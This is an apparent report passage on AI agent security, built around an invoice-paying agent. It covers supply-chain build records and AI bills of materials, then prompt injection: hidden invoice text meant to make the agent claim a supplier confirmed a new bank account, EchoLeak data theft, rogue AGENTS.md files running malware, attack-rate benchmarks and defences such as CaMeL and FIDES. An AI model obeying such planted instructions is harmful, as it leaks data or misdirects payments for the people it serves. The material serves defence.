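The malicious version 1.26.1 of Microsoft's agent-framework did not match any release in the project's repository. According to Read, it also depended on version 1.26.0 of the project's core package, whereas normal releases come with a core package of the same version number.

If Microsoft had attached a build record to every release, customers could have set their installers to require one that named the project's repository and a tagged release. A package that someone built elsewhere and uploaded directly would have had no such record, so the installer would have refused it without having to detect the malicious code. This would have protected even customers who tried to install the package before it was removed.

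A missing build record is suspicious only if the project normally provides one. GitHub says the open-source community already investigates packages that suddenly stop using trusted publishing, because an attacker may have uploaded them with stolen credentials. Requiring records makes the source repository a more attractive target, since an attacker who can run the project's own build gets a genuine record, as happened in the Red Hat case.

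### Bills of materials for AI

A build record covers one component, while a bill of materials lists all the components in a system. The list is mainly useful after somebody discovers a flaw. If the PDF library in the invoice agent has a serious bug, the company can search its lists for that library instead of inspecting every program.

For this to work, the list has to include the components' own dependencies, since a malicious package can arrive through one of them, as LiteLLM did. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by CISA and 17 partner agencies, calls for listing every component at every depth. If a flawed component isn't on such a list, the company should be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect it.

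The July 2026 guidance adds fields for each component's hash and the list author's signature. Under the guidance, authors should also distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. The signature shows who wrote the list and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the list is complete, and CISA suggests analysing the software to look for components the author left out.

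The two widely used formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, and both have entries for models and datasets. A shortened CycloneDX entry for the invoice model might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "invoice-model",
  "version": "3.2",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..."}],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "base-model"}]
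  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {"datasets": [{"ref": "old-invoices-2025"}]}
  }
}
```

The last two fields record the model's ancestry and training data. If the company later finds forged examples among the old invoices, it can search for every model trained on them.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum set of elements for AI systems, divided into seven groups. The elements cover some parts of the invoice agent better than others.

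| Part of the agent | What the G7 guidance includes | What the company could add |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Producer, version, hash, ancestry, training methods, known limitations | The results of its own test invoices |
| Dataset | Origin, hash, sensitivity, licence, any dataset it derives from | Who approved the examples |
| Prompts | No separate element | The hash and version of the standing instructions |
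| Tools | Software tools, external services and how data flows between them | The hash of each tool's description, and its permissions |
| Skills | No separate element | The hash of the whole folder |

The working group considered adding an element for how much a system can decide on its own, which would help show how damaging a compromise could be. It recognised the element's importance but left it out, partly because countries may cover autonomy in other rules. The same list could therefore describe both an agent that drafts payments and one that sends them, unless the company records the permissions itself. The group also says a list is not enough without tools that compare it with reports of known flaws.

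### What a list misses while the agent runs

An ordinary component list may give an MCP server a single entry, although the server's tool descriptions can affect everything the agent does. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) proposes a more detailed list. It records each tool's description and inputs, marks the risky inputs, and shows whether the tool reads outside material or performs a sensitive action. It also records whether the server checks requests and keeps logs.

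They tested whether these fields could reveal six common design mistakes. The list was enough to check for four of them, such as a payment address that accepts any text. It achieved an F1 score of 0.727 on those four, where 1 means finding every mistake with no false alarms. The other two, text passing from one tool to another and text in an image affecting a later tool call, appeared only in records of runs. For the invoice agent, a list could show that it has an email reader and a payment tool, but not that a particular attachment influenced a particular payment.

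A list made at build time also can't include everything the agent will load later. The agent may fetch new tool descriptions from a server, open a memory note or follow a skill that downloads new instructions. CISA describes a similar problem with cloud software, which can change so often that a new list for every change might overwhelm both the provider and the customer. The harness can partly make up for this by saving the version or hash of everything it loads during each run.

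Shen and colleagues' skill loader checks hashes and enforces an approved list of permissions. Verification on the user's computer adds less than half a millisecond. In tests of skills that are harmless alone but harmful together, the system stopped 90.2% of attacks. A hash check alone could not have stopped these attacks, because nobody had altered the individual skills.

If somebody copies a flawed skill and changes its name and wording, a search for the original won't find the copy. *SkillTrace* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such copies by comparing the text, the code and the order of operations separately. It had an F1 score of 0.898 on a benchmark of 820 altered copies and 751 unrelated or independently written skills. Its matches are candidates for a person to review, because two skills for the same task can resemble each other by chance.

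### Official guidance and legal duties

The G7 elements are voluntary, though they could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). CISA's guidance creates no new requirements either. It covers AI software but adds no AI-specific fields. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a more technical guideline. The version in BSI (2025) calls for at least CycloneDX 1.6 or SPDX 3.0.1.

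The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, is law. It applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, the deadlines are:

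| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited flaw | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the fuller notification |

Stewards, the Act's term for organisations that support open-source projects, must also report to the extent that they take part in development. The Act's remaining main requirements, including a bill of materials in each product's technical documentation, apply from 11 December 2027.

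If the invoice company builds its agent only for its own use, these duties would normally fall on its software suppliers. Suppliers don't have to publish their component lists. Shortly before the Act was adopted, BSI (2024) explained that manufacturers would keep the lists to manage flaws and give them to the authorities on request. A company that wants to see a supplier's list should therefore ask for it in the purchase contract.

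## Instructions hidden in the material an agent reads

Signatures and component lists cover the software that the invoice company installs, but not the emails and attachments its agent reads, which anyone who knows the address can send. An attacker can use prompt injection by hiding instructions in these messages, without stealing a password or tampering with a package.

### From an invoice to an action

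Suppose a thief copies the furniture supplier's invoice, changes the bank account, and adds text for the agent that a clerk would not notice. The extraction software returns all the text in the file, visible or not, and the harness adds it to the context. Any text in the context can change which tool request the model makes next, and the harness runs that request unless a rule in its code forbids it.

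The altered account number by itself is only false information. The agent compares it with the supplier record, finds a mismatch and asks the finance staff. The added text is meant to change how the agent handles the mismatch. It might lead the agent to tell the staff that the supplier has already confirmed the new account. The payment tool described earlier takes the account from the supplier record, so the thief would still need a person to change that record. If the tool accepted an account number from the model, one successful injection could redirect the payment.

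Web pages, files, tool results and the misleading tool descriptions covered earlier all work the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that makes an agent forward private messages when its user only asked for a summary of the inbox. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Chu traced every attack on tool use in the survey of 116 papers to one cause, "principal trust inversion". Roughly, the agent gives outside text the trust it owes to a principal, somebody entitled to instruct it.

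### Why the input has no reliable separator

A language model has no equivalent of a processor's ability to mark an area of memory as data and refuse to execute anything stored there, or of the parameterised queries that protect databases. The markers that a harness puts around the invoice are tokens too. If the harness strips imitation markers from incoming text, outsiders can't forge them, and the real ones reliably show the model where the invoice starts and ends, but how the model uses them still depends on its training.

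A sentence is an injection if its author had no right to decide what it tells the agent to do, and the wording also can't show whether the author had that right. Honest invoices are full of instructions, such as to pay by 30 December or to quote a reference number. The agent should follow most of them, so a model that ignored every command in a document would handle invoices badly.

### Measuring resistance

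The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A tester plants instructions in material the agent will read, gives the agent an ordinary task and checks whether it follows the planted instructions.

An agent that refuses all work would score perfectly on resistance to attack, so testers also need to measure task success under attack, the share of attacked runs in which the agent still does its job. Suppose two agents process the same 100 genuine invoices, each of which leads them to an email containing planted text. The first agent follows the text once and handles 95 invoices correctly. The second never follows it but unnecessarily hands 60 invoices to staff. The second is more resistant, but the company might well prefer the first if the worst payment it could be tricked into making is small.

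Testers also count successful attacks in different units. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* distinguishes the rate per attempt from the rate per scenario, which is the share of test environments where at least one attempt worked. If testers make ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and five attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per scenario is 10% if all five successes were in the same scenario and 50% if each was in a different one.

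Tests also differ in whether the attacker can adapt. A fixed test replays a stored collection of attacks. It is easy to run and repeat, so it is useful for comparing a model with its successor, but the developer may have trained the model on similar attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attack based on how the agent responds. A fixed test will usually understate what a determined attacker could do.

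The number of attempts can matter more than anything else. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

```
1 − 0.99^n
```

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 50% at 69 attempts, just as an agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. A thief who sent one invoice a day would reach that point in ten weeks, and the invoices might not stand out in a mailbox that receives several hundred a month.

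Real success rates grow more slowly than this with repeated attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a test by the security company Gray Swan found that strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

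The likely reason is that some setups are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one setup in ten gives way to 10% of attempts and the other nine never do. The average success rate is then 1% per attempt. If every setup had that rate, about 95% of them would have failed after 300 attempts each, but in this example only the weak 10% will have. For a company with the weak setup, an attacker who tries that many times is almost certain to succeed. Companies should therefore look for results that cover many attempts, on tasks like their own.

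### Ranking, marking and detection

Developers train models to rank the sources of their instructions. The developer's rules usually come first, followed by the operator's standing instructions and the user's requests. Text returned by a tool comes last and has no authority of its own. The training includes conflicts between these levels and rewards the model for following the higher one. It also has to include harmless documents, or the model would learn to distrust everything it reads. A well-trained invoice agent would use the order number on an invoice but disregard a claim on the same page that the approval rule doesn't apply.

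The ranking is useful only if the model can tell which level a piece of text belongs to, so the harness marks untrusted text. It can enclose the text between delimiters, preferably chosen at random for each request so that an outsider can't guess them. It can also alter the text, for instance by putting a special character between the words, so that every part of a long document carries the mark. Altered text may be harder to read accurately, a drawback when it contains account numbers. Marks also disappear when the model summarises a document in its own words, just as trust labels get lost in an agent's memory.

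A detector is a separate program that doesn't rely on the main model's judgement. Anthropic uses two kinds. One, which it calls a probe, inspects tool results before the model acts on them and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. The other, a classifier, blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Claude Code's default mode uses both, so an attack has to get past the probe and the classifier.

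If each check missed 10% of attacks and the misses were independent, only 1% would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because an attack that resembles routine business might get past both checks for the same reason. For an invoice agent, a fraudulent request to update a supplier's details looks much like an honest one.

False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. The 12-step invoice run might produce 12 tool results. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless results, it would interrupt about 11% of these runs unnecessarily, or about 45 a month at 400 invoices.

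The measured benefit of such safeguards varies widely. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 with its written reasoning turned on succeeded 31.5% of the time per attempt without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With reasoning off and safeguards on, none succeeded. An earlier test had Claude Opus 4.6 use a graphical interface, where the agent looks at a screen and clicks. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a company can't apply a rate from one kind of work to another.

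### Results for recent models

The most detailed recent results are for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. Gray Swan tested the model on a benchmark it built with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and model developers. The benchmark's 37 scenarios cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. In each, the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as a leak of private data or an unintended payment. Gray Swan collected attacks from public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked well against several models.

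| Model | Test | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | General filters, none specific to injection | 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten, 1.0% for 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Same | 0.4%, 3.6%, 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Same | 0.6%, 4.9%, 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions | Not specified | 3.77% on average |
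| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LivePI, an outside benchmark | Listed as a base model | 29.6% |

Most of the attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 were on graphical interfaces. The invoice agent works through defined tools, so attacks on this benchmark might succeed against it less often than the average. But the benchmark uses stored attacks that nobody adapted to Fable 5.1, and adapted attacks might succeed more often.

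The OpenAI figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which covers OpenAI's update of 3 August. The other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to attack other models, generated these attacks. The difference suggests that a boundary between user and operator is easier to defend than one between instructions and a document the agent has to use.

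The Gemini result is older. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, dates it to May 2026 and lists 27.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark. All these models have successors, so their ranking may have changed.

The table's figures for Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol are not directly comparable, so the nearly 38-fold gap does not measure how much more resistant Fable 5.1 is. The two companies used different scenarios and attacks, and OpenAI averaged over its own test environments. Comparisons between developers are also uncertain on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic understands that other developers' models run through their public services, which may or may not include extra safeguards. Models that competition participants attacked directly also tend to do worse, because many of the stored attacks fit them. Anthropic therefore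 reports results only for models that the competitions did not target. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5 used a scale that runs in the opposite direction, a robustness score for known attacks on connectors where higher is better.

A figure may also describe more than one model. When one of Anthropic's general filters blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The cybersecurity filter blocked requests in some of the benchmark's scenarios. Anthropic reports the combined result because its customers get the same combination, but a company whose requests never trigger the filter relies on Fable 5.1 alone.

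The benchmark also changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July that 2.0% of the time, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. In the September results, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. By then Anthropic was reporting on nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and had begun testing with the fallback to an older model. A company comparing two models should take both figures from the same version of the test.

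Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, though the model was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The invoice company would have to look up the results for the version it uses, then test that version in its own harness.

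### Progress since October 2025

In October 2025, researchers from several AI companies and universities reported that many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them.

Models have become harder to attack since then. The three Claude models in the table were tested on the same edition of the benchmark, so their results can be compared directly. The attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5, released in June 2026, to 1.0% for Fable 5.1, released less than three months later.

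Developers also test more often with attackers that adapt. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's summary of the Fable 5 card, gives adaptive attacks on coding tasks a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, so it can search for new attacks instead of repeating old ones. These results are more relevant to the October finding than the Gray Swan figures. However, the developers ran the tests themselves, and an outside attacker may find an attack that their automated attackers missed.

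The most striking result is for browser agents, where The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. Opus 5 could still have some weakness. If one scenario in 43 were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. Real web pages may also differ from the test scenarios, which this calculation doesn't account for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

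### Cases outside the laboratory

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, arose because Copilot could bring an outsider's email into the same context as a company's internal documents. When an employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, hidden text in the email could make Copilot put internal data into its answer in a form that sent the data to the attacker, without the employee clicking anything. The security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers, so customers did not have to install an update. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

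The repair closed one way for data to leave, but the model still has no separator between instructions and data, so a similar flaw could appear in another assistant that reads outside email, can access internal files and can send information out.

The second case involves files that agents treat as instructions by design. Programmers commonly use a file named AGENTS.md to tell a coding agent how to work on a project. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, reported on 26 October that such a file among a user's downloads could lead agents to run malware, because they would read whatever it contained.

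Training a model on a ranking of sources may not help much here, because developers want agents to follow this kind of file. The harness needs to determine which copies the agent should follow. It could load instruction files only from folders the user has approved, and treat any other file with the same name as ordinary data. The rule for the invoice agent is simpler, because no emailed file should ever become part of its standing instructions.

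Neither these two cases nor test results show how often criminals succeed with prompt injection. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. That probability also depends on how many people try an attack and what the agent can do.

### Whether training can make the risk small enough

The optimistic view rests on the falling rates. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a comment quoted by Willison (2026), and said this excited him more than any of its other scores. On this view, a model doesn't have to be perfect, because companies already accept that clerks sometimes pay forged invoices and might accept an agent that does so less often.

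The comparison with clerks is imperfect because clerks differ from one another. A forged invoice that deceives one may fail with the next. But thousands of companies can run the same model, so a text that works at one of them has a good chance of working at many others until the developer responds. The attacker can also practise on their own account, where failed attempts don't alert the intended victim.

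Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. It advises designers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, and to consider whether a language model is suitable at all where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. In August 2025 the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By the following summer he had also noted progress, in a post titled *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

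OpenAI's position shows that the two views overlap. It trains its models to resist injection and publishes the results, but according to The Decoder, it admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The disagreement is mainly about what a designer may assume once the measured rate of successful attacks is very low, and less about whether that rate can reach zero.

Training a model on successful injections makes those attacks and similar ones less likely to work, but nobody can read the model's weights and list the texts that would still succeed. Defences against SQL injection are easier to verify, because a reviewer can read a program's code and confirm that it uses parameterised queries. The measured success rate of injections against a model covers only the attacks that somebody tried. It may be a good guide to the risk from ordinary criminals, who reuse attacks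 they find, but a poor guide to the risk from a skilled attacker with time to experiment.

The risk also depends on how much damage an agent can do. Suppose an invoice agent could pay any account up to €10,000 without approval, and each injection had a 0.1% chance of success, the rate for Fable 5.1 on a single attempt. A thief who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once, so the company's expected loss would be roughly €950, even if it stopped the agent after the first theft. The emails would cost the thief almost nothing. At the same success rate, attacks on an assistant that only drafts summaries for one employee could do far less damage.

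For payments, the NCSC's assumption is therefore safer at present. A tenfold improvement in the model would usefully cut that expected loss to about €100 per thief. However, the company can verify that the payment tool has no field for a bank account, but not that a better model would withstand the next attack.

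## Designs that limit what untrusted data can cause

A payment tool with no field for a bank account protects the company even when an injection has taken over the model. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, apply the same idea to whole agents. They say that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must have no way to trigger a consequential action, such as a payment or a leak of private data. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of model can guarantee this, but think that an agent built for one job can. In a guide for businesses, OpenAI similarly says that policy controls have to keep working when the agent is mistaken or misaligned.

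### Two rules of thumb

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out all at once. An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, collect private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

The invoice agent has all three if it can email suppliers. It needs the incoming mail and the company's records, so the company would have to restrict what the agent sends. The harness could allow messages only to addresses in the supplier record. That would keep strangers from receiving anything, but a dishonest supplier might still trick the agent into revealing a competitor's prices. Fixed message templates would prevent most such leaks.

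Restrictions on where an agent can send data can easily miss a route. Claude's web tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but not an address that an injection had invented to carry private data. However, the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. According to Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Ayush Paul showed in July 2026 that a website could use such links to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the tool's ability to follow them.

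OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in June 2026. It limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but a prompt injection can still make an answer wrong. Willison approves of it because the limits don't depend on another model's judgement. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker trying to steal data.

Willison's rule covers only theft of data, and a thief who redirects a payment doesn't need to learn anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases too. It says that within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

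- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not run without either a person approving its actions or "another reliable means of validation". The invoice agent has all three because it reads strangers' emails, uses the payment system and schedules payments. Code that compares every payment with the purchase order and the supplier record arguably counts as reliable validation, at least for the account and the amount.

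Willison welcomed the broader rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), a newsletter he publishes as simonw. On the forum Hacker News, simonw soon objected that Meta's diagram marks untrusted input combined with the power to change things as safe, although that combination can cause harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public website could deface the site.

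Meta says that following the rule is not enough, since a user may confirm a warning without reading it. In a study that Willison describes, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas the agent's automatic checks would have blocked 89% of the commands. A manager who approves two large payments a day may be more careful than a programmer who approves commands every few minutes, but a design that frequently asks for approval will get little protection from doing so.

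### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent that follows their principle.

| Pattern | What it permits | What it gives up | Fitting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions | The model never sees the results, so it can't react to them | Sending a customer the link to their last order |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Changing the plan in response to what it reads | Emailing today's schedule to a manager |
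| Map-reduce | Separate model calls each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Reasoning across the full text of several documents | Finding this month's invoices in a folder |
| Dual model | A planner uses tools, and a model without tools reads untrusted text | The planner's view of that text | Choosing a hotel by the user's criteria |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Steps the program doesn't provide for | Paying routine invoices |
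| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request after turning it into a query | Answers that reflect details of the request | Quoting a price from a database |

The patterns leave an attacker different amounts of influence. In the schedule example, an attacker who hides text in a calendar entry can't add a recipient but can rewrite the email. With map-reduce, a malicious file can at worst be counted as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by sending a real invoice.

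These designs can make an agent much less useful. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered for a coding agent, a model without tools converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, whose names might be limited to 30 characters. The coding agent sees that list but no explanations or sample code, which programmers often rely on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because no single one is likely to be enough against every kind of attack.

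### From two models to CaMeL

Willison proposed the dual-model design in 2023. A privileged model, the planner, receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools processes untrusted text. The planner never receives the quarantined model's output. It uses a placeholder such as "$address" instead, and ordinary software fills in the value when a tool needs it.

This prevents untrusted text from adding a step, but the text can still supply a bad value. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes could make the quarantined model return a different address. The planner would still follow its original steps, but it would send the document to the wrong person.

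Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. **Plan.** The planner sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. **Run.** A custom interpreter, ordinary software without a model in it, carries out the program one operation at a time.
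3. **Read.** When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must return a value of a set type, such as an email address.
4. **Track.** The interpreter attaches tags to every value, called capabilities, which record where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from others carries their history too.
5. **Check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

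In Bob's case, the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes. If the policy allows sending documents only to known contacts, the interpreter stops and prompts the user.

The quarantined model has an easier job than the planner, so it can be smaller and may even run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the planner would then never see the user's documents.

### An invoice in CaMeL

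The invoice company's own payment tool takes the account from the supplier record. Suppose the company switches to its bank's MCP server, whose payment tool accepts any account number. For the furniture invoice, the planner might write this program:

```
email    = read_email("88301")
invoice  = ask_quarantined_model("Extract the invoice data", email,
               fields = order number, amount, bank account)
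order    = get_order(invoice.order_number)
supplier = get_supplier(order.supplier_id)

if invoice.amount == order.total and invoice.account == supplier.account:
    schedule_payment(supplier.account, order.total)
else:
    ask_staff(invoice, order, supplier)
```

The interpreter records the origin of each value as it runs:

| Value | Recorded origin | Can a payment use it? |
|---|---|---|
| invoice.account | Email 88301, through the quarantined model | No, it is untrusted |
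| supplier.account | Supplier record | Yes |
| order.total | Purchase order | Yes |

The company's policy for the payment tool might be:

```
before schedule_payment(account, amount):
    allow only if
        account is an unchanged copy from the supplier record
        amount plus earlier payments stays within the order
        a manager has approved any total above €10,000
    otherwise refuse and alert the finance staff
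```

If a thief sends the invoice with a different account, the comparison in the program fails and the invoice goes to the staff. Hidden text can make the quarantined model return any account number, but the program never uses that number for the payment. The policy also catches some honest mistakes. If the planner had written "invoice.account" in the payment line by mistake, the interpreter would have blocked the call because that value came from an email.

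The policy names the exact record that the account must come from, so a supplier's email can influence which order the company pays but not where the money goes. A dishonest supplier could still get paid for chairs it never delivered, unless the policy also requires a delivery record. Simply labeling data "trusted" or "untrusted" would be too crude here, because the order number came from the email. Under a strict rule, everything the program looks up with that number would also be untrusted, and the interpreter would block every payment.

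### Labels for trust and secrecy in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that keeps the ordinary agent loop. The planner chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one, instead of writing the whole program in advance. Every piece of data carries one label for trust and one for secrecy.

When the system combines data, the result gets the stricter label. It is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and David may read a price list, then the readers of a summary of both are

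```
{Anna, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}
```

FIDES checks two basic policies before a tool call. A consequential call may go ahead only if trusted data led to it, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. The company can loosen the rules for individual inputs, for example by letting a message contain untrusted text as long as its recipient is trusted.

The planner's context has labels too, so once the planner has read one supplier's email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and it can't schedule a payment. FIDES therefore hides any value that would make the context less trusted and shows the planner only a variable name. For an email, the planner might see the date but not the text.

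Sometimes the planner needs information about the hidden text before it can choose a step. FIDES lets it query a quarantined model that can answer only in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among four carries two, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions. A policy can allow the planner to read such short answers.

This would help with the invoice that bills 38 chairs against an order for 40. The quarantined model could return one of four results: "matches", "quantity differs", "price differs" or "other". If the result is "quantity differs", the planner can search for a delivery problem, even though nobody planned that search. Hidden text could cause the wrong result, but it couldn't add a fifth, so the company only has to make sure that whatever the agent does after each of the four results is safe.

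### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Costa and colleagues used its 97 tasks to compare an ordinary agent, the same agent with policy checks, and FIDES with policy checks. All three ran on GPT-4o, and these are the shares of tasks they completed when nobody was attacking:

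| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

In the benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES with policy checks. The automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers discounted them after inspection. Without the policy checks, 21 attacks still succeeded against FIDES, so hiding the data is not enough by itself.

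Much of the loss came from GPT-4o's errors with variables, such as confusing their names or making calls that needlessly brought untrusted data into the context. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a model that reasons before answering, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. With o1, it also came within 6.3 percentage points of the ordinary agent when both ran without checks. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably lose less.

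The researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to choose its labels without knowing which data future attacks will use, and any source it wrongly labels as trusted is a gap in the protection.

CaMeL shows a similar trade-off. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which covers three of the four environments, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of tasks without a defence and 28.1% with CaMeL. CaMeL reduced the success rate of the benchmark's stored attacks from 50.4% to 0.3%. Attacks that *AutoDojo* generated for the test also succeeded 0.3% of the time. The completion rate with CaMeL depends heavily on the model, since GPT-5.4-mini completed 66.7% of tasks.

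Repeating the prompt is a simpler defence, but it gives much weaker protection. When *CapLite* (2026) tested it on eight models, 969 of 7,432 attacks (about 13%) succeeded.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies off and on. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. CaMeL's protection in that category therefore came almost entirely from its policies, whereas in FIDES, hiding the data stopped most of the attacks and the policies stopped the rest. The paper also reports that a system called RANDORI achieved near-perfect security while completing about as many tasks as the baseline, so strong security may not require a large drop in completed tasks.

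### Time and tokens

CaMeL is slow because each task can involve writing a program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model several times, as *ToolFence* (2026) explains. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured the cost on AgentDojo during attacks:

| Average per task | Gemini, no defence | Gemini with CaMeL | Llama, no defence | Llama with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 seconds | 165 seconds | 14 seconds | 105 seconds |
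| Tokens read | 11,924 | 126,572 | 22,770 | 89,720 |
| Tokens written | 811 | 22,727 | 467 | 3,242 |

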